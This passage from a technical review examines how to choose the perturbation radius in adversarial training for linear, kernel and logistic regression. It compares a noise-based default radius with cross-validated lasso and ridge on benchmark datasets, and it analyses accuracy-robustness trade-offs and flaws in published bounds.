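Chetverikov (2024), in *Tuning Parameter Selection in Econometrics*, concludes that bootstrap penalties for lasso have solid guarantees, whereas cross-validation is intuitively attractive but needs more theory. Stein's unbiased risk estimate is also intuitively attractive but needs more theory. It avoids held-out data by adding a correction for overfitting to the training error. For lasso with the same noise variance σ² for every example, the correction is 2σ²/n times the number of nonzero coefficients. Stein's method assumes Gaussian noise and needs a value for σ, so using it to choose a radius would lose one of the main advantages of adversarial training.

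*Selecting Penalty Parameters of High-Dimensional M-Estimators Using Bootstrapping after Cross Validation* (Chetverikov and Sørensen, 2025) combines the two approaches. It uses cross-validation only to obtain residuals, then bootstraps the effective noise from them. This requires only one bootstrap, whereas the method of Lederer and Vogt repeats the bootstrap for each penalty in a grid.

In simulations, cross-validation did not consistently have lower estimation error than the combined method, and the combined method was better for drawing conclusions about individual coefficients. The combined method also applies to losses other than squared error. Cross-validation could likewise supply the residuals for the bootstrapped noise ratio suggested earlier.

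### The default radius against cross-validated lasso

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the default radius on seven regression datasets in their 2024 paper. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the test outcomes that the predictions explain. A model that always predicts the mean outcome has an R² of about zero. The "fixed ridge" column uses the standard setting of the Python library scikit-learn, without tuning.

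| Dataset | ℓ∞, default radius | Lasso, cross-validated | ℓ2, default radius | Ridge, cross-validated | Fixed ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Diamonds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| House sales | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Air pollution | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| US crime | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
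| Wine | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The default ℓ∞ radius never gave a lower root-mean-square error than cross-validated lasso. The two errors were equal to two decimal places on three datasets, and the default's error was 0.02 higher on average. The largest gap was on the air pollution data, where the default's error was about 11% higher (0.49 against 0.44). The default ℓ2 radius likewise never gave a lower error than cross-validated ridge regression.

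These comparisons change both the training method and the way of choosing its parameter. Separating the two effects would require cross-validating the radius on the same data, which Ribeiro and colleagues did not do. The way of choosing the parameter probably explains most of the gap. The two methods have nearly identical paths on the diabetes data, so a cross-validated radius should predict about as well there as a cross-validated penalty.

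Ribeiro and colleagues also report lasso with scikit-learn's standard penalty, which has an R² of zero or slightly below on every dataset. If the inputs and outcomes are standardised, that penalty sets every coefficient to zero, because a nonzero coefficient would require an impossible correlation above 1 between an input and the outcome. Beating this weak baseline shows only that the default radius adapts to the data better than a constant that can't work on this scale.

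Fixed ridge regression is a more useful baseline. It scored within 0.01 of the default ℓ2 radius on six of the seven datasets, so those six hardly test the rule. On the air pollution data, the default ℓ2 radius scored 0.71 and fixed ridge scored 0.61. This is the best evidence in the table that noise statistics help when cross-validation is unavailable, but it comes from only 60 examples. The high scores on this dataset are also somewhat surprising for such large default radii (about 0.5 for ℓ∞ and 0.8 for ℓ2 if the inputs were uncorrelated).

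The abalone data has 4,177 examples, so a small sample can't explain the gap. The task is to predict a shellfish's age from eight inputs, mostly measurements of its size and weight, which are probably strongly correlated. The best linear model may therefore need large coefficients of opposite sign, as in the simulations above. Even a small radius would then make predictions noticeably worse.

Whether the model was linear often mattered more than the radius. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, scored 0.97 on diamonds and 0.87 on house sales. The linear models did better on the two smallest datasets, where gradient boosting scored only 0.30 (diabetes) and 0.63 (air pollution).

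#### Wheat genetics

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend the method for problems with far more inputs than examples, and they note that genetics software often avoids cross-validation. The wheat data are closer to this setting, and on them ℓ∞-adversarial training with the default radius had an R² of 0.35, compared with 0.38 for cross-validated lasso.

The difference in R² is small compared with the uncertainty. The bootstrapped interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the resampled results, was 0.27 to 0.46 for adversarial training and 0.27 to 0.41 for lasso, so the data are consistent with a modest advantage for either method. Bootstrapping the difference itself would be more informative, because an unusual set of test plants affects both methods.

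#### Synthetic data

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated two kinds of data for which the default radius performed about as well as cross-validated lasso. In one, only some of the inputs had nonzero coefficients. In the other, every input was a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables, usually just one, and the outcome depended only on those variables. Many real datasets resemble one of these. They do not claim similar performance for a third design, in which every input had a small effect of its own. One would expect a noise-based radius to be too large there, because each effect can be weaker than the chance correlations that the radius suppresses.

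The result for sparse coefficients must depend on the sample size and the strength of the signal. For the design of Chetverikov and colleagues, also sparse, the rough calculation above implies an R² of about 0.3 for the default radius with 100 examples, compared with nearly 0.8 for cross-validated lasso. With 400 examples, the values are about 0.72 and 0.81. The default radius doesn't fall nearly as far short of cross-validation on any of the seven real datasets as it does here with 100 examples, but only two of those datasets have fewer than 1,000 examples.

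Ribeiro and colleagues also criticise cross-validated lasso for selecting too many variables, but their benchmarks measure only prediction, so they can't show whether the default radius selects variables better.

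## Does a radius chosen for accuracy protect against attack?

A radius chosen for accuracy gives some protection in small samples and very little in large ones. The default radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the threat radius doesn't depend on the sample size. With uncorrelated standardised inputs, the default ℓ∞ radius is about 0.17 for the 442 diabetes patients and 0.015 for the 54,000 diamonds. If attackers can move each input by 0.2 standard deviations, the diabetes radius is close to the threat radius, while the diamonds radius is about a thirteenth of it. With ten uncorrelated inputs, the default falls below 0.2 at about 310 examples.

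### Seven datasets under attack

Ribeiro and colleagues retested the models they had used to benchmark the default radius on clean data, this time on inputs attacked with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. Neither the default radius nor the cross-validated lasso penalty was chosen using information about this attack. The table gives R² under attack, along with the default radius for uncorrelated inputs.

| Dataset | Default radius | R², default adversarial training | R², cross-validated lasso |
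|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Diamonds | 0.015 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House sales | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Air pollution | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| US crime | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Adversarial training did better than lasso on every dataset, although lasso had matched or beaten it on clean inputs. The advantage was smallest on diamonds and house sales, the two largest datasets, where the default radius is furthest below 0.2. Both methods also lost a lot of accuracy on these two datasets. On diamonds, R² fell from 0.89 to 0.64 even with adversarial training.

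The most striking result is on the abalone data, where lasso's R² under attack is −0.37. Always predicting the mean outcome would do better, scoring about zero under any attack because it ignores the inputs. Adversarial training with the default radius avoided most of the damage, even though that radius is only a quarter of the attack radius.

The ℓ1 norm of the coefficients probably explains this. The closed form gives the attacked error from the clean error, the radius and this norm, so we can estimate the norm from the reported scores. If the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times the root-mean-square error, as for normal errors, the norm on abalone is about 2.7 for lasso and 1.1 for adversarial training, in standard deviations of the outcome. On diabetes the norms are about 1.1 and 0.5, but on diamonds they are about 1.6 and 1.5. The estimate works poorly for air pollution, where the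 norm seems too small for the model's clean score. The abalone estimates fit the earlier suggestion that the best linear model for that dataset needs large coefficients of opposite sign, which even a small radius suppresses.

These results show that, at one attack size, the default radius protects better than a penalty chosen for clean accuracy, but not that adversarial training protects better than lasso in general. The two methods have similar paths, so a heavier lasso penalty might have done as well, and cross-validation scored under attack would have chosen a heavier one. The comparison also leaves out adversarial training at a radius of 0.2, the obvious choice for an analyst who knows the threat, so we can't tell how much protection using the default lost.

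Ribeiro and colleagues also varied the attack radius on their synthetic data with hidden variables and again report a significant advantage over lasso under attack.

### A bound on the gap between attacked and clean error

For any linear model, the coefficients limit how much an attack can hurt. Let δₜ be the threat radius, and let the clean and attacked errors be the mean squared errors on new examples before and after the worst shift. The worst shift increases each absolute residual by δₜ‖β‖∗, so it increases the root-mean-square error by at most that amount:

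√(attacked error) − √(clean error) ≤ δₜ‖β‖∗

In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues applied this bound to the minimum-norm interpolator. They call the left-hand side the robustness gap and bound it by

(δₜ/δ̄) · √(adversarial training error at δ̄)

where δ̄ is the interpolation threshold. This seems to say that a high threshold makes the model robust. But all the interpolator's residuals are zero, so the square root equals δ̄ times the norm of the interpolator. The threshold cancels, which leaves the general bound.

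A second inequality in their appendix bounds the norm of the interpolator by the mean absolute outcome divided by the threshold δ̄, so the gap is at most δₜ/δ̄ times the mean absolute outcome. In the earlier example with outcomes 1 and 3 and an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.5, a threat radius of 0.1 gives a gap of at most 0.1/0.5 × 2 = 0.4.

As Ribeiro and colleagues added inputs, the threshold rose relative to the typical size of the inputs, and the interpolator became more robust to attacks whose radius was a fixed percentage of that size.

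#### Different norms in training and attack

This protection can disappear if the attacker uses a different norm. If an analyst trains with an ℓ2 radius and the attacker is limited in ℓ∞, training controls ‖β‖₂, but the damage depends on ‖β‖₁, which can be up to √p times larger for p inputs. The bound from Ribeiro and colleagues therefore has an extra factor of √p, which is about 3.2 for the ten diabetes inputs and 235 for the 55,067 genetic inputs in the wheat data.

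The full factor applies only when all the coefficients have the same absolute value. With s nonzero coefficients, it is at most √s. No extra factor arises in the other direction, because ‖β‖₂ never exceeds ‖β‖₁. Judged by this bound alone, ℓ∞ training is therefore safer for an analyst who is unsure of the attack norm, provided that the clean error is acceptable.

#### Fitting the noise

Fitting the training data too closely can do more harm under attack than on clean inputs. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) tracked clean and attacked error while training a neural network on regression data. In one setting with two inputs, clean error rose by 14% between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, while attacked error rose much more. The best time to stop training was also considerably earlier for attacked error. These results suggest that, for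 a linear model, a radius below the interpolation threshold is riskier under attack than its clean error indicates.

### Why the best training radius can differ from the threat radius

With unlimited data, training at the threat radius is optimal because the training objective then equals the error on new examples under attack. With finite data, a different radius can do better, as Ribeiro and colleagues found in some of their 2023 experiments.

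One reason is that the training radius also has to prevent overfitting. Another is that every radius below the interpolation threshold gives the same model. If the threat radius is below that threshold, training at the threat radius fits all the noise, and a larger radius may do better.

A rough calculation shows the size of the difference for ℓ2 attacks, independent standardised inputs, small radii and many more examples than inputs. Noise makes the least-squares coefficient vector too long on average, so some extra shrinkage helps. The best training radius is then about

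δₜ + 1.25(p − 1)σ / (n‖β*‖₂)

For a dataset the size of the diabetes data in which signal and noise have equal variance, the second term is about 0.026. A threat radius of 0.2 would then call for a training radius of about 0.23. For a dataset the size of the diamonds data the second term is about 0.0002, so the analyst can simply train at the threat radius. (The second term shrinks faster than the default radius because it only reduces prediction error, whereas the default has to set every coefficient to zero when the outcomes are pure noise.)

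### The trade-off in Gaussian linear regression

Training at the threat radius lowers clean accuracy. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* calculates this reduction exactly for ℓ2 attacks, independent standard normal inputs and Gaussian noise. With unlimited data, the clean error is σ² + ‖β − β*‖₂², which is smallest at the true coefficients β*. The error under attack also depends on the length of β, so shrinking the coefficients can reduce it.

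A model is on the optimal trade-off curve if no other model improves one error without worsening the other. The models on this curve are all multiples of the true coefficients β*, ranging from β* itself to the multiple with the lowest attacked error, so the only choice left is how much to shrink β*.

The next table gives the values of these formulas for the paper's main example, where the threat radius is 0.5 and the signal and noise each have variance 1.

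| Multiple of the true coefficients | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 (lowest attacked error) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under this attack, a model with the true coefficients does slightly worse than one that ignores the inputs. Shrinking the coefficients by a fifth raises the clean error by 4% and achieves about two thirds of the possible reduction in attacked error. Achieving the remaining third raises the clean error by another 19 percentage points.

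As data accumulate, the default radius shrinks and moves along this curve toward less protection against attack. When the number of inputs p is large, the default ℓ2 radius is about 1.25√(p/n), where n is the number of examples. It equals the threat radius of 0.5 at about six examples per input and falls to 0.125 at 100. Ignoring sampling error, the fitted coefficients at 100 examples per input are about 0.9 times the true ones and the attacked error is 1.93, so the default achieves about two fifths of the possible reduction in attacked error. With 10,000 examples per input, the attacked error is within 1% of its value at the true coefficients.

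The paper proves that adversarial training can reach any point on the optimal curve as the number of examples per input grows, so the method itself isn't the problem. The analyst only has to choose the right training radius, which depends on the threat, the noise, the signal and how much the analyst values clean accuracy.

Accuracy and robustness conflict less when there are fewer examples than inputs. In the paper's calculations and simulations, raising the training radius from zero to a moderate value reduced the clean error in this case because it limited overfitting. The reduction was steeper when the number of examples was closer to the number of inputs, and it weakened only once examples outnumbered inputs. At ten examples per input, raising the radius from zero barely changed the clean error at first, then increased it quickly. A radius chosen for clean accuracy is therefore less likely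 to help against attacks when examples far outnumber inputs.

The trade-off also occurs in classification, and more data does not remove it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that in one classification problem, training with any positive radius lowers clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case.

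The answer also depends on how error is defined. When Xing and colleagues measure attacked error against noiseless outcomes, robustness doesn't increase clean error up to a threat radius of about 0.80, because the true coefficients still minimize attacked error. Beyond that radius, the clean error of the most robust model rises until it equals the attacked error at a radius of about 1.25.

### When robustness costs little accuracy

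In *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024) extend the analysis to correlated normal inputs and any attack norm, again with unlimited data. They ask how low the error under attack can be if the model may lose only a given share of the signal variance.

Their answer uses the near-optimal penalty described earlier, λ = δₜ² on the squared dual norm. The share of the signal variance lost under this penalty determines what they call the free-lunch threshold. An analyst who can accept that loss needs no further compromise, because some model within the tolerance is about as robust as any model can be. An analyst with a stricter tolerance should lower the penalty until the loss is acceptable, but the error under attack may then be much higher.

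In the example above, λ is 0.25, which multiplies the true coefficients by 0.8. The loss is 4% of the signal variance, and the attacked error of 1.85 is about 5% above the minimum.

"About as robust" means within a constant factor, which is a loose standard here because even the true coefficients have an attacked error only 17% above the minimum. The theory is more useful with many inputs, because the ratio between these two errors can then grow without limit.

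One such case has independent inputs with variance 1 and true coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, under an ℓ∞ attack. The later coefficients add almost nothing to the predictions, but together they add a lot to the ℓ1 norm. With a million inputs, the norm is about 14.4, so an attack of radius 0.07 can move every prediction by about 1. Without noise, the true coefficients have a clean error of zero and an attacked error of about 1.02. Keeping only the first ten inputs loses 6% of the signal variance but lowers the attacked error to about 0.24.

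For ℓ2 attacks, Dohmatob and Scetbon consider correlated inputs, whose variance is concentrated in certain directions. They rank these directions from highest variance to lowest and assume that the variance and the squared true coefficient both fall as powers of the rank k. If the squared coefficients fall faster than 1/k, the length of β* stays bounded, and the true coefficients are close to optimally robust. If they fall like 1/k or more slowly, the length grows with the number of inputs, and accurate models are fragile even against attacks that are small relative to a typical data point.

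Dohmatob and Scetbon use published estimates of these powers to predict an unavoidable trade-off for one kind of kernel regression on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. But they model perturbations to the features that the kernel computes, whereas real attackers change pixels.

They also simulated least squares with up to 10,000 examples. As the sample grew, its error under attack approached that of the true coefficients. This error was far above the minimum when the squared coefficients fell slowly. With a fixed number of input variables, adversarial training at the default radius approaches the same coefficients, so more data would make it more accurate on clean inputs but leave it as vulnerable to attack as least squares.

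## Does the rule extend to kernel methods and classification?

The rule extends to kernel regression almost unchanged, because kernel regression is linear regression on transformed inputs. It also extends to logistic regression, but the simulated noise should consist of random class labels instead of Gaussian numbers. The evidence is better for kernels, where, on five real datasets, models trained with a default radius predicted about as well as models tuned by cross-validation.

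### Kernel regression as a linear model

Kernel regression fits curved relationships by replacing each input x with a longer list of features, φ(x), and fitting a linear model to the features. For a single input, the features might be x, x² and x³. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′) directly, so the analyst never has to write the features out, and there can be infinitely many of them. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

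k(x, x′) = exp(−c‖x − x′‖₂²)

which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The larger the width parameter c, the faster it falls.

The fitted function f replaces the coefficients. The prediction f(x) is the dot product of f with φ(x), and the norm ‖f‖ is the Euclidean length of f in feature space. Functions that vary rapidly have large norms. Kernel ridge regression minimises the training error plus λ‖f‖² and requires only the kernel matrix K, whose entries are k(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of training examples.

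### Perturbing the features

If f is curved, finding the worst shift of x is a hard problem with no general formula. In their 2025 paper on kernels, Ribeiro and colleagues avoid it by letting the adversary shift the features instead, by any d with ‖d‖ ≤ δ. This can move the prediction by up to δ‖f‖ in either direction so, as in the linear case, the objective becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + δ‖f‖)²

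This is ℓ2-adversarial training with φ(x) in place of x. The solver also carries over, with a weighted kernel ridge regression at each step.

The new objective is an upper bound on the loss under any input perturbation Δx for which φ(x + Δx) is within δ of φ(x). The feature adversary can make the same move, so its worst-case loss is at least as high. Most feature shifts do not correspond to any input, so an input adversary cannot always match the feature adversary.

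#### From a feature radius to an input radius

For the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between φ(x) and φ(x + Δx) is 2 − 2exp(−c‖Δx‖₂²). A feature radius of δ therefore covers every input shift of Euclidean length up to

√((1/c) · log(2/(2 − δ²)))

which is about δ/√(2c) when δ is small. With c = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.071. Ribeiro and colleagues print δ in place of δ², apparently because they used the squared distance as if it were the distance. Their version gives 0.23, which overstates the protection about threefold. An older result in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), for kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs, agrees with the corrected formula.

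The input radius depends heavily on c. Ribeiro and colleagues search values of c from 0.001 to 10, and over that range the largest input shift covered by a feature radius of 0.1 falls from 2.2 to 0.022. The kernel matters too. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖₁), has a sharp peak, so a small feature radius δ covers input shifts only up to about δ²/(2c) in the ℓ1 norm. If δ shrinks like 1/√n, the largest covered shift shrinks like 1/n.

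The upper bound can also be very loose. Let f be a single Gaussian bump, f(x) = k(x, x₀), which has norm 1. With δ = 0.1, the feature adversary can change any prediction by 0.1. An input shift within the covered radius changes the prediction by only 0.005 at the top of the bump and by about 0.06 where the bump is steepest. The 2008 paper stated that the two worst cases are equal. *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines" by H. Xu* (2013) disputed this, and at the top of the bump they differ by a factor of 20. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) also say in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that bounds of this kind are often over-conservative.

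### The error bound

To bound the in-sample prediction error, Ribeiro and colleagues write the outcomes as yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + σwᵢ, where f* is the true function, R is its norm, and the squares of the wᵢ average 1. Two numbers describe how well functions can fit the noise:

- γ is the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢg(xᵢ) over all functions g with norm at most 1.
- β is the largest value of the same average over all functions g whose squares at the training inputs average at most 1. (This β is a number, not the coefficient vector.)

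Their theorem says that the error is at most the smaller of

4(2σR/δ + R²)(δ + γ)²  and  4σδR + 10δ²R² + 16σ²β²

Setting δ = γ turns the first expression into 4(2σR/γ + R²)(2γ)² = 32σRγ + 16R²γ². For Gaussian noise and any kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the average of γ is at most 1/√n. An analyst can therefore choose a radius of order 1/√n without knowing σ or R and get an error bound of order σR/√n.

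Choosing λ for kernel ridge regression requires more information, because the best value depends on σ/R. The corresponding bound is 2(Rλ + σγ)²/λ, which is smallest at λ = σγ/R, where it equals 8σRγ. An analyst who doesn't know σ/R might set λ = γ, but the bound is then 2(R + σ)²γ, which stays above 2R²γ even if there is almost no noise.

#### A problem with the theorem

The first expression can't be correct for every radius. If f* = 0, then R = 0 and the bound is zero. But the zero-threshold calculation also applies to features, and it shows that the fitted function is zero only if δ is at least √(wᵀKw)/‖w‖₁. Since γ = √(wᵀKw)/n, this threshold is γ divided by the mean absolute value of w, or about 1.25γ for Gaussian noise. At δ = γ, the model therefore fits some of the noise and has positive error.

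The mistake seems to be in the proof's bound on the norm of the fitted function, (1 + γ/δ)R. If R is zero, this bound would force the fitted function to be zero at every positive radius. The rate is probably still correct, because the proof for linear models relies on Hölder's inequality, which also holds for features. The same argument should then give an error of order σR/√n once δ is 3 times the noise ratio.

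#### The faster rate

The second expression in the theorem can shrink faster than 1/√n. For a linear kernel with p inputs, β² is of order p/n, which gives the usual least-squares error of σ²p/n. But this requires δ below about (σ/R)(p/n), so the analyst again needs to know the noise level. If δ is proportional to 1/√n, the term 4σδR is too, and the expression shrinks no faster than 1/√n.

The second expression gives no useful bound for the Gaussian kernel, because a function with a large enough norm can equal the noise at every training input. Then β = 1 and the bound exceeds 16 times the noise variance. Ribeiro and colleagues quote a faster rate for Matérn kernels, a family with adjustable smoothness, but they derive it from a version of β that also limits the norm of g, and they say they adopt this version informally.

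### The default radius for kernels

In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set δ proportional to 1/√n but do not state the constant. The zero threshold suggests one. By analogy with the linear rule, the default would be the 95th percentile of

√(εᵀKε) / ‖ε‖₁

over simulated Gaussian noise vectors ε. If k(x, x) = 1, this percentile lies between about 1.25/√n and 2.46/√n. The lower value applies to a very narrow kernel, for which K is close to the identity matrix, and the upper value to a very wide one, for which all entries of K are close to 1. With 442 examples the radius is between 0.06 and 0.12.

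The noise statistics do not help choose the kernel. Ribeiro and colleagues still cross-validated c on the real datasets, so their method reduced the search from 20 combinations of c and λ to five values of c.

#### Simulated data

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the default with cross-validated kernel ridge regression on two targets, a smooth sine wave and a square wave that jumps between two levels. The table gives the estimated exponent when test error is written as a power of the sample size n. A value of −1 means that ten times as much data cuts the error tenfold.

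| Kernel | Sine, default radius | Sine, cross-validated ridge | Square, default radius | Square, cross-validated ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn 1/2 | −0.92 | −1.02 | −0.67 | −0.73 |
| Matérn 3/2 | −1.06 | −1.07 | −0.45 | −0.73 |
| Matérn 5/2 | −1.08 | −1.08 | −0.37 | −0.63 |
| Gaussian | −1.04 | −1.14 | −0.13 | −0.24 |

On the sine wave, the default radius did about as well as cross-validation, and with both the error fell much faster than the 1/√n rate in the bound. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the method adapts to the smoothness of the target. The square-wave results support this less well. With the Matérn 5/2 kernel, ten times as much data cut the error by 57% with the default radius and by 77% with cross-validation.

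The likely reason is the penalty on ‖f‖. Functions with a finite norm under these kernels are continuous, so they can only approximate a jump, and a close approximation has a very large norm. Cross-validation can select a smaller penalty, but the default radius is the same for both targets.

#### Real data

The next table gives R² on five of the datasets from the linear benchmarks, both on clean inputs and under an attack that shifts each input by up to 0.1. The last column gives results for a kernel model trained on ℓ∞ shifts of the inputs themselves, which solves the inner maximisation only approximately during training.

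| Dataset | Clean, default radius | Clean, cross-validated ridge | Attacked, default radius | Attacked, cross-validated ridge | Attacked, trained on input shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.13 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Air pollution | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| US crime | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Wine | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.17 | −0.15 |

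On clean data, the default did at least as well as cross-validation on every dataset, whereas the linear version did not always match cross-validated lasso. However, the cross-validation for ridge regression tried only four values of λ, spaced by factors of ten, and a finer grid might have given ridge regression a small lead.

The default did better under attack on all five datasets. As with linear models, a larger fixed radius can give more protection but reduce clean accuracy. On the abalone data, a feature radius of 0.1 raised R² under attack from 0.13 to 0.30 and lowered clean R² from 0.57 to 0.38.

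The last column is surprising, since training on input shifts should help against input shifts. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature version is easier to optimise. The scores in that column are so close to those of ridge regression, which has no adversary, that the input-space training may have had almost no effect. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that feature perturbations are the better defence in principle.

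### Several kernels at once

An analyst may want to combine kernels, for instance one for a patient's blood measurements and another for their genes. The prediction is then a sum of functions f₁, …, f_D, one for each kernel. Ribeiro and colleagues let the adversary shift the features of every kernel by up to δ, which gives the objective

(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − Σⱼ fⱼ(xᵢ)| + δ Σⱼ ‖fⱼ‖)²

A sum of norms tends to set whole functions to zero, as in the grouped version of linear adversarial training, so the method can drop kernels that contribute little. With one linear kernel for each input, the method reduces to ℓ∞-adversarial training.

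The same subgradient argument gives a zero threshold of maxⱼ √(yᵀKⱼy) / ‖y‖₁, where Kⱼ is the matrix of kernel j. An analyst could therefore set the radius by simulating this quantity with noise in place of y. The analyst should first put the kernels on the same scale, for the same reason as the columns in the linear case. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a solver for the multiple-kernel method but report no experiments with it.

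### The worst-case logistic loss

In two-class problems the outcome y is a label, −1 or +1, and a linear classifier predicts the sign of xᵀβ. Logistic regression minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−y·xᵀβ)). The product y·xᵀβ is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss falls as the product rises. A shift of size δ can lower the product by at most δ‖β‖∗, and some shift does so, which makes the worst-case loss

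log(1 + exp(−y·xᵀβ + δ‖β‖∗))

For x = (1, 2), β = (0.5, −1) and y = −1, the product is 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 lowers the product to 1.35 and raises the loss to 0.230. The same argument works for any loss that falls as the product rises. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) uses it with the exponential loss.

The only kinks in the classification objective come from the norm. Unlike the regression objective, it has no kink where the model fits an example exactly, because the worst shift for a given label and β is always the same. Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) remove the norm's kinks by replacing δ‖β‖∗ with an extra variable that must be at least as large, then solve the problem with gradient steps projected back onto this constraint.

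### A percentile rule for labels

The following rule is a derivation from the closed form, not a published method. At β = 0 every exponent is zero, and there the function log(1 + eᵘ) has slope 1/2. The subgradients of the average loss are therefore

(1/(2n))(−Xᵀy + nδz), for any z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1

Zero is among them exactly when δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/n. Since every label has absolute value 1, n equals ‖y‖₁, and the zero threshold is the same as for squared error, ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁. Adding an intercept that the adversary cannot perturb changes it to

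‖Xᵀ(y − ȳ)‖ / ‖y − ȳ‖₁

where ȳ is the mean label. This also matches the regression formula.

Only the simulated noise has to change. For each draw, the analyst shuffles the observed labels among the examples and computes this ratio. The radius is again the 95th percentile of the ratios. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, every ordering of them is equally likely, so the coefficients are all zero with probability at least 95%, apart from simulation error. The radius depends on the labels only through the sizes of the two classes. The rule is again a quantile universal threshold, now for adversarially trained logistic regression.

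The Gaussian default can be too large or too small for class labels. The table uses a normal approximation to compare the two rules for 442 examples with 10 uncorrelated, standardised inputs under an ℓ∞ attack. The Gaussian default is 0.167 in every row.

| Share of examples in the smaller class | Radius from shuffled labels | Chance of an all-zero fit to random labels at 0.167 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.133 | over 99% |
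| 20% | 0.167 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.222 | 70% |
| 5% | 0.306 | 26% |

The Gaussian default shrinks the coefficients more than the 5% level requires when the classes are the same size, but it often lets the model fit random labels when one class is rare, as in many medical datasets.

#### The lower limit

In classification, the counterpart to the interpolation threshold is the data margin, the largest distance, in the attack norm, that a linear boundary can keep from every training example while classifying them all correctly. If δ is below the margin, scaling up a suitable β drives the worst-case loss toward zero, so no finite β minimizes it. The classifier then fits every training label, including any wrong ones.

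Chen and colleagues assume a radius no larger than the margin. They prove that if the number of inputs is at least of order n² log n, the classifier can come close to the best possible error on both clean and attacked data, despite fitting the wrong labels. A radius below the margin is therefore not always harmful.

For ℓ2 attacks, the useful range between the two thresholds can vanish. In the earlier regression example with orthogonal rows of equal length, the ratio of the thresholds was the largest absolute outcome divided by the mean absolute outcome. Labels of ±1 all have the same absolute value, so this ratio is 1 and the thresholds coincide. A classifier without an intercept then fits every label at radii just below this shared threshold, and all its coefficients are zero just above it.

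### The Gaussian default on classification data

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the regression default on six classification datasets, but warned that most of the reasoning behind it may not apply to classification. The tasks included diagnosing breast cancer, recognising MNIST digits, predicting survival after heart failure and predicting a yes-or-no trait in the wheat data. They compared the results with logistic regression at its standard squared penalty. Performance was mostly comparable, and adversarial training was significantly better only on the wheat data.

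This is weak evidence for the rule, because neither method was tuned and the comparison doesn't show how far the default is from the best radius. The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the model ranks the examples. Shrinking all the coefficients by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so the metric would not reflect some of the harm from a radius that is too large. Repeating the experiment with shuffled labels and a cross-validated radius would be a better test.

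### Kernel classifiers

The kernel and classification extensions combine easily if the adversary perturbs features. The worst-case loss is then log(1 + exp(−y·f(x) + δ‖f‖)), and without an intercept, the smallest radius at which the fitted function is zero is √(yᵀKy)/n. Ribeiro and colleagues leave classification with kernels to future work.

Yadav and colleagues instead approximate the effect of input perturbations. For ℓ∞ shifts of size δ, they add δ times the sum of the absolute slopes of f at each training input to the logistic loss, along with a squared penalty on ‖f‖. This avoids the loose feature bound, but with a Gaussian kernel no radius makes f = 0 optimal, so there is no zero threshold to simulate. A function can have the right sign and zero slope at every training input, and a small multiple of it lowers the loss without incurring any slope penalty. Exact training on input shifts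 has the same problem when the adversary cannot reach the same point from examples of different classes.

The experiments also suggest that the radius is only one of several influences on robustness. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, the attacks changed each pixel by up to 40/255 of its range. Kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy without adversarial training, while kernel ridge regression with the same type of kernel kept 12.5%. Narrower kernels were also more robust, but a noise-based rule for δ does not determine the loss or the kernel width.

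## How are radii chosen for neural networks?

Most people who train neural networks adversarially copy the radius from earlier papers, or try several values and keep the one that scores best. Some newer methods adjust the radius during training, or the size of the attack steps. None of the methods in this section sets the radius by simulating noise, although one group of statisticians uses simulated noise to set a penalty on a network's weights.

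### Where the linear derivation breaks down

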